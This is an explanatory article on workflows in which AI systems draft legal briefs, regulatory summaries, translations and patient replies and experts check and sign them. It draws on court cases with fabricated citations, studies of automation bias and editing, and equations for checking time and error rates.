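# Checking AI first drafts in expert work: time saved and errors missed in law and regulation

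## What a draft-then-verify workflow is

In a draft-then-verify workflow, an AI system writes the first version of a professional document, and a qualified person checks, corrects and signs it. The AI system is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Lawyers use this workflow for court briefs, and at least one large drug company has tried it for its applications to regulators.

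A brief is the written argument that a lawyer files with a court, and much of its force comes from citations to earlier decisions. In this workflow, an AI model drafts some or all of the text, a lawyer checks it, and a lawyer signs it. Under the US federal rule quoted in *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025), at least one attorney of record must sign every pleading and written motion, and whoever presents the paper to the court certifies it after a reasonable inquiry. The workflow went badly wrong in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an employment dispute before the California Court of Appeal. The plaintiff's lawyer wrote initial drafts of the appeal briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors, and filed them without reading the enhanced versions. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

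The regulatory example is a summary of animal and laboratory studies. Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the summary is part of the case that the trial is reasonably safe. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used AutoIND, a system built on OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo, to draft these summaries for two past applications by Takeda, a pharmaceutical company. One application was based on 61 study reports totaling 18,870 pages. A regulatory writer with at least six years' experience then assessed the drafts, which never went to the FDA because Takeda had already filed versions written by people. When a company does file an IND, the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND content and format* (2011) requires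 the sponsor or its authorized representative to sign it. The signer may not be the person who checked the application, which must also give the names and qualifications of the people who evaluated the studies and judged the trial reasonably safe.

### The five steps

Someone first gives the system instructions and sources. AutoIND's software extracted the text of Takeda's PDFs, sorted it into the sections of the application and inserted it into prompts that followed the company's style guide. A missing report or a garbled table at this stage will damage the draft, however good the model is. In legal work, the problem is often the instruction. A lawyer may ask for a case supporting a principle that no court has adopted, and the California Court of Appeal noted, citing a bankruptcy court, that fabrication is more likely when little or no authority fits the request. *Legal Reasoning Is Not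 Lawyering* (2026) warns that when people use AI in place of a lawyer, the model may base its whole answer on a user's mistaken legal premise.

Next, the AI writes a draft. A language model composes text from likely continuations, so it can produce a perfectly formatted case name, citation and year whether or not the case exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing make this worse because the usual scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Supplying source documents helps because the model can draw on their text, but it doesn't guarantee that each sentence in the draft matches the source.

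Other explanations for false output have different implications for how far it can be reduced. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. The paper also points to human raters, who tend to favour answers that agree with them and whose preferences shape a model's later training. More hopefully, it cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

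Adding source material to a prompt can reduce fabrication but does not eliminate it. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator marked every mention of a statute or precedent in the models' answers as genuine or not. Prompts that added law to the worked examples produced fewer false mentions in every model tested, including OpenAI's o3, but did not eliminate them. Across the whole test, 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% for statutes. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on supplied documents, with trick questions about things that do not exist. With about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of material, 7 of 35 models made up answers less than 10% of the time, and GLM 4.5 did so only 1.19% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed under 10%. *How Much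 Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines tools that retrieve legal sources before answering, and notes that an answer with one unsupported claim is very different from an answer with several.

Newer models have since overtaken all of those named here, and drafts have improved. In *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, Henderson (2026) reports that the data consultant Damien Charlotin found fewer court cases involving invented citations in 2026, which he attributes to better models and greater awareness. But *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that prominent law firms were still filing invented material in April 2026.

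The expert then verifies the draft, which means comparing it with its sources, the governing rules and the question asked. Reading it through is not enough. For a citation, the expert checks whether the case exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether it supports the point. The Noland briefs failed all three checks. *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual* appears to be an invented case. *Schimmel v. Levin* is real, but it does not contain the passage attributed to it on repeated motions for summary judgment, and never mentions summary judgment. *Peake v. Underwood* is also real, but it has nothing to do with the second filing of a motion, which was the point at issue. A lawyer who checked only whether each case existed would have caught just the first of these errors.

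Sometimes the check does not happen. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reproduces much of a California appeal decision, *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, in which a lawyer used AI to add quotations to a brief during recesses in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them. She had verified the sources in an earlier draft and, after a brief exchange, believed he had checked the additions himself, so nobody checked them. The court ordered him to pay $1,500. It added that relying on the paralegal's check would have been improper even if she had done it, because State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output.

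Repairs made after the check can invalidate it. Whether an expert edits the text directly or instructs the AI to revise it, the document then contains words that nobody has verified. The Del Biaggio quotations got in this way. Repairs can also be extensive. Eser and colleagues found that 60–70% of cases needed material moved and 70–80% needed cutting. Their proposed procedure runs from ingesting documents through drafting, refining and verifying to publishing. Tracing the text back to its sources after refining it is a good idea, provided that nobody changes the text afterwards.

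Finally, the expert signs. When deadlines are tight, a document can reach the signer too late to be checked properly. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which local counsel received a brief containing false AI-generated authorities at the last minute and still took responsibility for the errors. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules but fined only the other two. Courts are also making the signer's promise more explicit. In November 2026, the federal appeals court in Denver adopted a rule requiring lawyers, and people representing themselves, to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, Henderson reports, the court can respond to a violation by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived or dismissing the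 appeal.

### How this differs from reviewing a junior's draft

Senior professionals have long signed work that others drafted. A partner reviews an associate's brief, and a senior regulatory writer reviews a junior's summary. In Noland, the California Court of Appeal, quoting a Florida federal decision, said that lawyers must check AI output as carefully as they would check a filing by a law clerk, an intern or another attorney. This comparison states the duty fairly but makes checking AI output sound more familiar than it is.

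A partner who doubts a sentence can ask the associate where it came from, and the associate can point to the page or admit to being unsure. A language model asked the same question generates more text, which also needs checking. A tool that links each sentence to its source passage is more useful, because the reviewer can open it.

The associate has normally also opened the sources. Someone quoting directly from a decision may miscopy or misread it, but is unlikely to quote one that does not exist. The partner can therefore trust much of the draft and concentrate on whether the argument works. With an AI draft, the reviewer may be the first person to open any of the cases. In Del Biaggio, the court concluded that the lawyer had apparently never looked at the cases he cited.

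Seniors also know what a junior's mistakes look like because they have made most of them themselves. A junior who can't find authority for a point tends to write something vague or admit the problem. The AI-supplied quotations in Del Biaggio instead stated exactly the proposition the lawyer wanted. One was supposedly from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, although his own research on the same issue in the trial court had found nothing of the kind. According to Reason's extract, the judges thought this should have been a red flag, though it is odd for a reviewer to have to suspect a passage only because it is so good.

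The gap varies between systems. AutoIND at least worked from the study reports themselves, and Eser and colleagues found that its faults followed regular patterns, such as long descriptions of methods that crowded out results. A reviewer could learn these patterns, though they may change when the vendor changes the model.

### Names for the errors

An error of commission is something wrong in the draft. For example, AutoIND gave a "no observed adverse effect level" for experiments that were not done in living animals. The term means the highest dose at which a study finds no harm to the animals, so it does not apply to those experiments.

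An error of omission is something the draft needed but lacks. AutoIND left out the required dose formulation analysis, which confirms that the animals received the intended dose, every time it was needed. Omissions are easy to overlook even when the purpose is to count errors. Eser and colleagues listed omitting this analysis in advance as an example of a critical error, then reported a 100% omission rate for it and no critical errors. Under their definition, both statements cannot be right. Legal ethics covers omissions too. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* summarizes American Bar Association guidance that lawyers must correct misstatements of law and fact before filing, as well as any failure to include controlling legal authority.

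Escaped errors are those still in the document when the reviewer releases it, such as the 21 false quotations in the Noland brief.

Automation complacency means that a reviewer checks an automated system less because it is usually right. For example, a lawyer might open every case cited in ten AI-drafted briefs, find nothing wrong, and file the eleventh without opening any. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. One AutoIND draft put the onset of an effect at 11 hours when the correct figure was 7. A writer who saw the 7 in the study report but kept the 11, assuming the software had found a better table, would be showing this bias. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite research by Buçinca and others in which people often followed an AI's wrong suggestions even when they would have chosen better on their own.

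### Time and remaining errors

To judge the workflow, we need to know the total time to a signed document and the errors left in it. The total time includes preparing the inputs, drafting, checking and repair, but published figures often leave some of this out. Eser and colleagues report a 97% cut in drafting time, from roughly 100 hours to 3.7 hours for one application and 2.6 for the other. The shorter times cover only the production of a complete first draft and exclude the hours an expert would need to bring it up to filing standard. The 100 hours is an untimed estimate based on writers' experience. The study did not measure the errors left in a signed document, because the assessor graded first drafts and nobody produced final versions.

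Either of these numbers is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse. The lawyer in Noland spent no time reading his enhanced briefs, and a lawyer who redid all the research behind an AI draft might save no time. Missed errors also take up other people's time, which doesn't appear on the drafter's timesheet. In Del Biaggio, the lawyer took more than three months after learning of the problem to send a letter withdrawing the misstatements, and the court pointed out that opposing counsel and judges have to do the work of correcting such errors.

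## How checking a draft differs from writing one

Writing a document forces an expert to make checks that a reviewer can skip. A lawyer who wants to quote a case has to open it, and may then notice that the line comes from the dissent. If the quotation is already in an AI draft, she can finish the brief without opening the case.

Writers also have to decide which issues matter. Someone summarizing thousands of pages of animal studies sees all the findings while choosing which to include. A reviewer starts with the findings the software selected. If it left out a finding about the liver, nothing in the draft will prompt her to look for one.

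A writer also tends to form an answer before there is a draft to agree with. Someone who expects a sum to come to about 400 will question a calculator that shows 4,000, but without that estimate they may accept it. The lawyer in Del Biaggio could have compared the AI's quotations with his own earlier research, which might have stopped him.

A reviewer can still open every source, list the issues and work out her own answer before reading the draft. But that is much of the writer's job, and it is tempting to skip it when the draft looks fine. She could also start the problem herself and bring in AI later. A trial in Minnesota has tested AI at different stages of legal work.

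### Three kinds of check

The simplest check is to trace a claim to its source, as a lawyer does with a citation. This takes access and patience more than expertise. Anyone who opened the right study report could have seen that the 11 hours AutoIND gave should have been 7.

A reviewer needs to know the field to check a draft's reasoning. Every figure in a paragraph can match its source while the conclusion is wrong or a term makes no sense in context. For example, AutoIND misused "no observed adverse effect level," and a reviewer who compared the numbers without knowing what the term means would have missed the error.

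Reviewers can test a draft's reasoning by asking what it takes for granted. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plan for a writing task along with the resulting draft. Some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, and others had to consider how the result would change if a key step changed. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding mental effort. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so reviewers may misjudge which checks work for them. The study used general writing tasks, so the effect on lawyers checking a legal argument could be larger or smaller.

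To find what is missing, the reviewer starts with a list of what the document should contain, rather than with a sentence in the draft, and looks for each item. The list has to come from outside the draft, such as from a regulation, a checklist or the expert's own analysis, because the draft usually contains no sign that an item was omitted. Someone who did not know that an AutoIND draft needed a dose formulation analysis could have thought the draft was complete without it.

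A reviewer could ask an AI model to write the list. That may help, but a model that left something out of the draft may leave it out of the list too.

### A draft in which every sentence is true

Suppose a restaurant chain phones a clothing company and orders 400 jackets at $50 each, with the chain's logo woven into the fabric. The company has made half of them when the chain cancels. Nobody has signed anything. The company's lawyer asks an AI system about enforcing the contract, and it drafts this:

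> Section 2-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code generally requires a signed writing to enforce a contract for goods priced at $500 or more. The jackets are goods, and the total price was $20,000. The chain signed nothing, so it can raise the lack of a signed writing as a defense.

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law, and nearly every US state has adopted its rules on sales of goods. The lawyer checks the first sentence against the statute and finds it accurate. The price matches the order notes. The reasoning is also sound, because the chain can raise this defense.

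But the defense will probably fail. The same section makes an exception for goods made specially for one buyer that the seller cannot sell to others in the ordinary course of its business. The exception applies if the seller has made a substantial beginning on the goods before learning of the cancellation, in circumstances that reasonably indicate they are for that buyer. Half the jackets are already made, and they have the chain's logo on them. A client who relied on the draft might abandon a good $20,000 claim.

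To find the exception reliably, the lawyer needs a list of questions for this type of dispute. Does the rule cover the sale? Is there a sufficient writing? Does an exception apply, such as special manufacture, a written confirmation between merchants, an admission in court, or goods that the buyer has already paid for or accepted? She would notice the omission at the last question, because the draft doesn't answer it and hints at an exception only with the word "generally."

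She might also find the exception by luck if she opens the whole section to check the first sentence, since the exception is only two subsections further down. She may never see it if she clicks a link that shows only the supporting passage. Such links make it faster to trace a statement to its source, but they also remove some of the accidental reading that a writer does.

### Anchoring and dependent verification

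After reading the draft, the lawyer may start by asking how strong the chain's defense is, when she should be asking whether her client can enforce the contract. This is anchoring, in which a first answer influences later judgment even when that answer is wrong. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent research by Rastogi and others, which found that anchoring on AI output increases when people have less time to decide. A lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline may therefore be more prone to it.

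Survey researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. When people describe their jobs in their own words, a coder assigns each description to an occupation, and a second coder may check the result. The second coder either chooses an occupation without seeing the first coder's choice (independent verification) or sees that choice and decides whether to change it (dependent verification). Reviewing an AI draft is dependent verification of a much longer answer.

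Beck and colleagues use four principles from work on survey coding by Lyberg and others (2012) to explain why a second coder lets errors through. People try to save mental effort, and accepting an answer is easier than working one out. They use rules of thumb instead of judging each case afresh. Liking, familiarity or trust in the source can override their reasoning. They also expect a system to be logical, so when an answer looks odd, they assume there is a reason for it. A lawyer who meets an unfamiliar case in an AI draft might think the software has searched more widely than she has.

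Beck and colleagues tested some of this by having 2,784 people in the US check carbon dioxide figures from company reports. The figures appeared to be AI suggestions, but the researchers controlled them. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. People who were skeptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked automation, and paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. These results fit the principles about effort and trust. The researchers did not test whether people expect systems to be logical, because they could not observe that expectation.

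Reading a number from a table is far simpler than reviewing a brief, and the participants were online workers with no professional license at stake. But correcting an error takes, if anything, more work in law. A lawyer who rejects a citation has to find another authority or rebuild the argument, while accepting the citation takes no work.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion can overstate quality, since the suggestion may have influenced all of them. They also cite evidence that people's errors are more systematic when they correct machine suggestions than when they work without them. If a partner and an associate both read the AI draft about the jackets and agree with it, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than two lawyers reaching it separately.

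### How people edit AI text

If fluent text discourages scrutiny, people should change less of it. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* using abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new abstract for each of 45 computer science papers from 2024, working from extracts of the paper. They then recruited 297 people online with backgrounds in computer science, who each edited three abstracts with the extracts alongside, producing 891 edited versions.

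The researchers randomly assigned people to edit either AI abstracts or the published human ones, and told only some of them where the text came from. Everyone earned $15, and another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. The reviewers did not know which abstracts had started as AI text.

People who did not know whether AI or a human had written an abstract changed an average of 245 characters in the AI abstracts and 310 in the human ones. They rated the AI abstracts as more readable, 73 out of 100 against 68. People generally changed less in abstracts they found more readable.

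Participants with doctorates did the reverse and changed more of the AI text. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience with academic writing helps people recognize the quirks of AI prose. This is plausible, but people with doctorates may differ from the others in many ways, and may just have stronger opinions about style.

When people were told that AI had written an abstract, the average edit fell from 245 characters to 211, a difference small enough to be chance. When they were told that a human had written it, the average fell from 310 to 248, which was statistically significant. The paper's conclusion describes AI abstracts as receiving more extensive edits after disclosure, but its averages show a decrease.

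In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used keystroke records from 869 of the editing sessions to sort edits into adding, cutting, substituting and restructuring. They left out 22 sessions in which people appeared to have used AI. Among people with at least a master's degree, knowing that a text came from AI lowered the share of restructuring edits by 16 percentage points and raised the share of substitutions by 19. Knowing that a text came from a human had roughly the opposite effect.

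Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as stigma against AI text. Another explanation is that people who expect factual errors look for individual words to replace. Keystroke data alone can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the AI's choice and order of points were more likely to be kept. Even after editing, the AI abstracts had clearer sentences than the human ones, but their ideas were less well connected.

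None of these figures measures how many errors people found. Changing "11 hours" to "7 hours" counts as two characters, while rewriting a clumsy opening might count as 150 without correcting an error. Hazra and colleagues did not plant errors in the abstracts. Their reviewers judged whether each edited abstract did justice to the research by comparing it with the published one, and the acceptance rate was between 71% and 77% in all four groups. A law firm that tracked how heavily its lawyers edited AI drafts would learn something about their habits, but it would not learn whether the briefs were correct.

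### Translators who correct machine output

Professional translators have corrected machine output for years, a job they call post-editing. Translation researchers have counted errors, and some have compared post-editing with translating from scratch.

The study closest to legal drafting, *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context* (Killman and Rodríguez-Castro, 2022), used machine translation technology that is now outdated. Its Google Translate output dates from shortly before the system moved to neural networks, when it assembled translations from phrases found in large collections of translated text. The researchers gave 26 translators two English legal passages of about 250 words each, a workplace drug policy and an order for release from custody. Each translator put one into Spanish from scratch and corrected Google's version of the other. They could use the internet, but no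 other machine translation.

Post-editing took an average of 56.6 minutes, compared with 67.1 for translating from scratch. With so few people, that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The difference in quality was clearer, with an average of 14.5 errors in the post-edited versions and 22.9 in the translations from scratch. For most of the translations, the grader did not know which method had produced them.

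The draft helped, but some of its mistakes stayed in the finished translations. In the drug policy, the draft translated "users" as *usuarios*, which suggests computer users, and some translators kept it. Some also kept an overly literal translation of "shall be terminated," where the policy meant that the employee would be fired. They did not keep *convicta* for "upon conviction," a more obvious mistake.

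Two translators finished in under 30 minutes with passing scores, but at least half of the points they lost came from machine errors they had left uncorrected. One of them edited actively but not always where the text needed it, making 23 unnecessary changes, a few of which introduced new errors.

*Machine translation for language access in government settings* (2026) tested newer systems with 27 professional translators, who worked on government legal documents, again from English to Spanish. Post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch, and overall quality was similar. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced better translations than the other two systems, Google Translate and DeepL, which both used neural networks by then. GPT-4 is now old, and similar overall quality does not mean that the two methods left the same errors.

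Better drafts can contain errors that are harder to spot. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada repeated a 2014 experiment in 2017, again having Japanese students correct Google's translation of the same 486-word English Wikipedia extract about Steve Jobs. The older system's draft had 31 major errors, and the students fixed 77.7% of them. The 2017 draft, from Google's neural system, had 10, and a new group of students fixed 68%. The finished translations still had fewer major errors in 2017, an average of 3.2 compared with 6.9 in 2014.

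The newer draft had only 10 errors, so a single difficult one could move the rate by 10 points, and these were different students. On a scale where 0 means no change, the amount of editing fell from 0.247 with the older system to 0.210 with the neural one. Yamada had earlier measured 0.229 when students revised their own first drafts. Students seem to have changed less of a fluent machine translation than of their own writing, even though they said correcting the newer output took about as much effort as correcting the old.

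Pointing reviewers to likely errors doesn't necessarily make them faster. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main test, 24 of them corrected output from the translation model NLLB 3.3B, some with suspicious words highlighted and some without. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, and the highlights marked most of them. No type of highlighting made people consistently faster. Compared with a later round in which everyone worked without highlights, about two-thirds of the translators who had used them had been slower with highlights on biomedical texts and faster on social media posts.

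Translation is also an easier case than law because a translator can compare the draft with the original line by line and notice a missing sentence. The lawyer with the jackets has no original to compare against. Highlighting that only marked words in the draft wouldn't help her either, since all of those words are fine.

### When a draft helps the expert

A draft can also contain points that the expert would have missed. Half of Killman and Rodríguez-Castro's translators said the machine output reduced the time they spent looking up terms. For example, it gave them the right Spanish for the legal sense of "contempt" and a standard phrase for "felony charge." This probably helps explain why Killman and Rodríguez-Castro found fewer errors in the post-edited versions.

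Similarly, if the AI draft had mentioned the exception for specially made goods, a lawyer who had forgotten it could have looked it up in minutes. Recognizing a relevant rule is much easier than remembering one. A draft is therefore most useful for the issues it includes, and an expert who lists the issues herself before reading it can benefit from those without relying on the draft to find the rest.

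Reviewers may also find errors that writers overlook in their own work. A lawyer who types the wrong one of two similar company names knows which company she meant and may miss the mistake, while another reader has only the text to rely on. The keystroke study offers some support for having a second person review a draft, since edits improved the weakest passages most on the researchers' measures of style. However, the edits also tended to make the best passages worse, and both effects could be partly statistical, because unusually high and low scores tend to move toward the average when measured again.

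This advantage depends on the reviewer not sharing the draft's mistake, but the person reviewing an AI draft often wrote the instructions for it. If she told the system that the jackets were ordinary stock, it may have left out the exception for that reason, and the draft will seem to confirm her belief. A colleague who starts from the client's documents is more likely to notice the logo.

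## When an AI draft saves time

An AI draft saves time when instructing the system, waiting for it, checking the draft and repairing it together take less time than writing the document from scratch. Lijo (2026) combines these four times in one equation in *Counting the Bandages* and also counts the errors left at the end. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

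### The time equation

On average, the time a person spends on an AI-drafted document is:

expected time = instructions + waiting + V + q × s(V) × R

V is the checking time, and q is the draft error rate, the share of drafts with an error that matters. If a draft contains such an error, s(V) is the chance that the reviewer finds it within V minutes, and R is the time needed to repair it. The last term is small when drafts are usually right, because few need repair.

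Suppose a lawyer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, 2 minutes waiting for the draft and 30 minutes checking it. One draft in five has an error that matters, she finds 90% of these errors, and each takes 20 minutes to repair. Her expected time per document is 10 + 2 + 30 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 20), or 45.6 minutes. She misses the other 10% of errors, so 2% of her finished documents contain one. If she stopped checking, her timesheet would show only 12 minutes per document, but 20% of her documents would contain an error.

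Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. The first compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes, leaving both wrong figures in. Skipping the check saves 28 minutes at first, but it takes more time overall if someone later spends more than 14 minutes dealing with each wrong figure.

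### A ceiling on the speedup

Even when a draft needs no repairs, someone has to give the instructions, wait and check. If writing the document from scratch takes H minutes, then:

maximum speedup = H / (instructions + waiting + V)

If checking a brief takes a quarter as long as writing it, an AI draft can make the work at most four times faster, even if the draft is instant and perfect. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

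Review time can greatly limit how much time an AI draft saves. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had based on their own work. For a set of 220 tasks, experts estimated that the work took them 404 minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a result in about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster, but reviewing a result took 109 minutes. OpenAI's announcement, which Lijo quotes, said that the best models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts. Neither speed figure includes time for checking or repair.

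The GDPval paper also estimates the time saved once checking and redoing drafts are both counted. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time, and the paper assumes that an expert would redo the whole task in the other 61% of cases. Adding 4.5 minutes for drafting, 109 for checking and 0.61 × 404 for redoing gives an average of about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises this to 1.39. An older model, GPT-4o, wrote drafts faster than GPT-5 but won only 12.5% of the time, so trying it once and redoing the failures would have slowed the experts to 0.87 times their usual speed.

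It is probably too pessimistic to assume that every losing draft must be redone, since a draft can be usable without being better than an expert's work. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work bad or catastrophic only about 29% of the time. If an expert redid just that share of the losing drafts, the same arithmetic would give a speedup of about 2.2. Lijo calculates the two extremes instead of choosing a figure. The speedup is 1.12 if every losing draft needs a complete redo, and 404 / (4.5 + 109), or 3.56, if repairs take no time.

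GPT-5 is no longer current. A better model would raise the lower figure but hardly change the upper one, because even an instant draft would need 109 minutes of review, which limits the speedup to 3.7.

The 109 minutes is also a rough figure. It measures how long graders took to assess work the first time they saw a task, which is different from checking a document before signing it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people would probably review faster with practice, and that supervisors often review human work too. If a supervisor would have spent 109 minutes on the human version anyway, the maximum rises from 3.56 to about 4.5. But the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, and it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, which experts saw in roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts.

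### How long to check

Each extra minute of checking tends to find less than the one before. To describe this, Lijo borrows a formula from search theory:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

κ (kappa) is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error in the draft. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

Now suppose that an escaped error costs someone c minutes later on. Finding it first saves c − R minutes, because the repair itself takes R. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. What it saves is:

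q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) / κ

This is the chance that the draft has an error, times the saving from finding it, times the chance of finding it in that particular minute. Setting the saving equal to 1 and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† is the draft error rate below which even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time it takes.

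In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes. That makes q† 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts have an error, the reviewer should check each one for 12.3 minutes. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 contain an error, and she finds about 92 of them. If only 1% have an error, she should check each draft for about 50 seconds, and she finds one or two of the 10 errors. Eight or nine errors escape in both cases. She spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking each of the better drafts, but the finished documents are no more accurate.

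This result is odd, but it makes sense for a reviewer who is trying to save time. As the drafts improve, she uses the whole benefit to shorten her checks, so the documents get no better until the draft error rate falls below q†. Above that level, making errors easier to find does improve the documents. If links to the source pages cut the search time from 5 minutes to 2.5, q† would fall to about 0.42%, and so would the share of documents with an escaped error.

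The answer depends heavily on whose time counts. If a lawyer counted only the hour she would later lose herself, and not the time of opposing counsel and judges, she would set c at 60 minutes, which makes q† 10%. She would then conclude that drafts with a 10% error rate were not worth checking. Some losses, such as a client's claim, are also hard to express in minutes.

The model also assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters and that repairs never introduce new ones. Lijo found that the logarithmic rule fails with other search formulas. The reviewer also has to know q, which takes many audited drafts to estimate. The model predicts that a reviewer who underestimates q will finish faster and miss more errors, as AI reviewers did in Lijo's experiment.

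### Errors that more checking won't find

The search formula also assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find every error, which is doubtful for omissions. The lawyer with the jackets could compare the draft with her order notes all day and never discover the exception for specially made goods.

Suppose instead that the reviewer can recognize only a share d of the errors. This extension is not in Lijo's paper, but it follows from the same reasoning. The chance of finding an error becomes d × (1 − e^(−V/κ)), and the best checking time becomes κ × ln(qd/q†). As long as checking still pays, which requires qd to be greater than q†, the share of documents with an escaped error is:

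q(1 − d) + q†

The first part is the errors she cannot recognize, and the second is the errors she could have found if she had kept looking. The table uses the same costs as before and compares a reviewer who can recognize every error with one who can recognize 80% of them.

| Draft error rate | Best checking time (all recognizable) | Escaped errors | Best checking time (80% recognizable) | Escaped errors |
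|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 11.2 min | 2.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 7.8 min | 1.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 0 min | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% |

With this change, better drafts do lead to better documents, because they contain fewer of the errors that the reviewer wouldn't recognize. Spending longer on the same check won't catch those errors, so she needs a different one, such as comparing the draft with a list of issues from another source or asking a colleague who knows something she doesn't.

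### The break-even error cost

Even if people disagree about how much time an escaped error takes to deal with later, they can calculate the break-even point, at which that time cancels out the time saved by the AI draft. The break-even point is the time saved per document divided by the number of extra escaped errors per document. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. The break-even point is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes per error, so the tool saves time overall if dealing with an escaped error takes less than 10 hours.

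"Extra" here means compared with working without AI, since people also make mistakes. Sometimes there is no trade-off between speed and accuracy. Killman and Rodríguez-Castro's legal translators made fewer errors when they corrected machine output, and were probably faster too.

Lijo also calculates the break-even error cost for an experiment on consultants by Dell'Acqua and others. The researchers chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that OpenAI's GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. A third group, which had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right.

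GPT-4 alone saved 6.8 minutes per consultant but added 0.139 wrong answers, so it saved time overall only if each added wrong answer took less than 49 minutes to deal with. With the overview, the limit was 47 minutes. Dealing with a mistake that quickly might be possible if a colleague spotted it straight away, since redoing the task would take about 38 minutes. It is much less likely once a client has acted on the answer.

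On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25% faster and produced better work. Another task was too difficult for GPT-4, though current models may well handle it. That task looked like ordinary work, so the consultants had little warning to check it more carefully.

### Short documents

A doctor can often answer a patient's message in about a minute, so a draft can't save much writing time. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, tested GPT-4 drafts at UC San Diego Health in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no drafts.

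Across 10,679 replies, drafts increased reading time by 21.8%. Time spent writing the reply fell by 5.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the group that got drafts first, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. The replies were 17.9% longer, and some physicians liked their warmer tone. The drafts may have improved the replies without saving time, but the trial did not measure whether patients were better off.

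The averages include messages for which the physician ignored the draft, and this may be common. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another GPT-4 pilot, by Garcia and others, in which clinicians used only 20% of the drafts. Clinicians lose any time they spend reading a draft they don't use. The pilot also found no change in reading or writing time, although clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings across more studies, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Editing may be less tiring than starting from nothing, which is a benefit even if it takes just as long.

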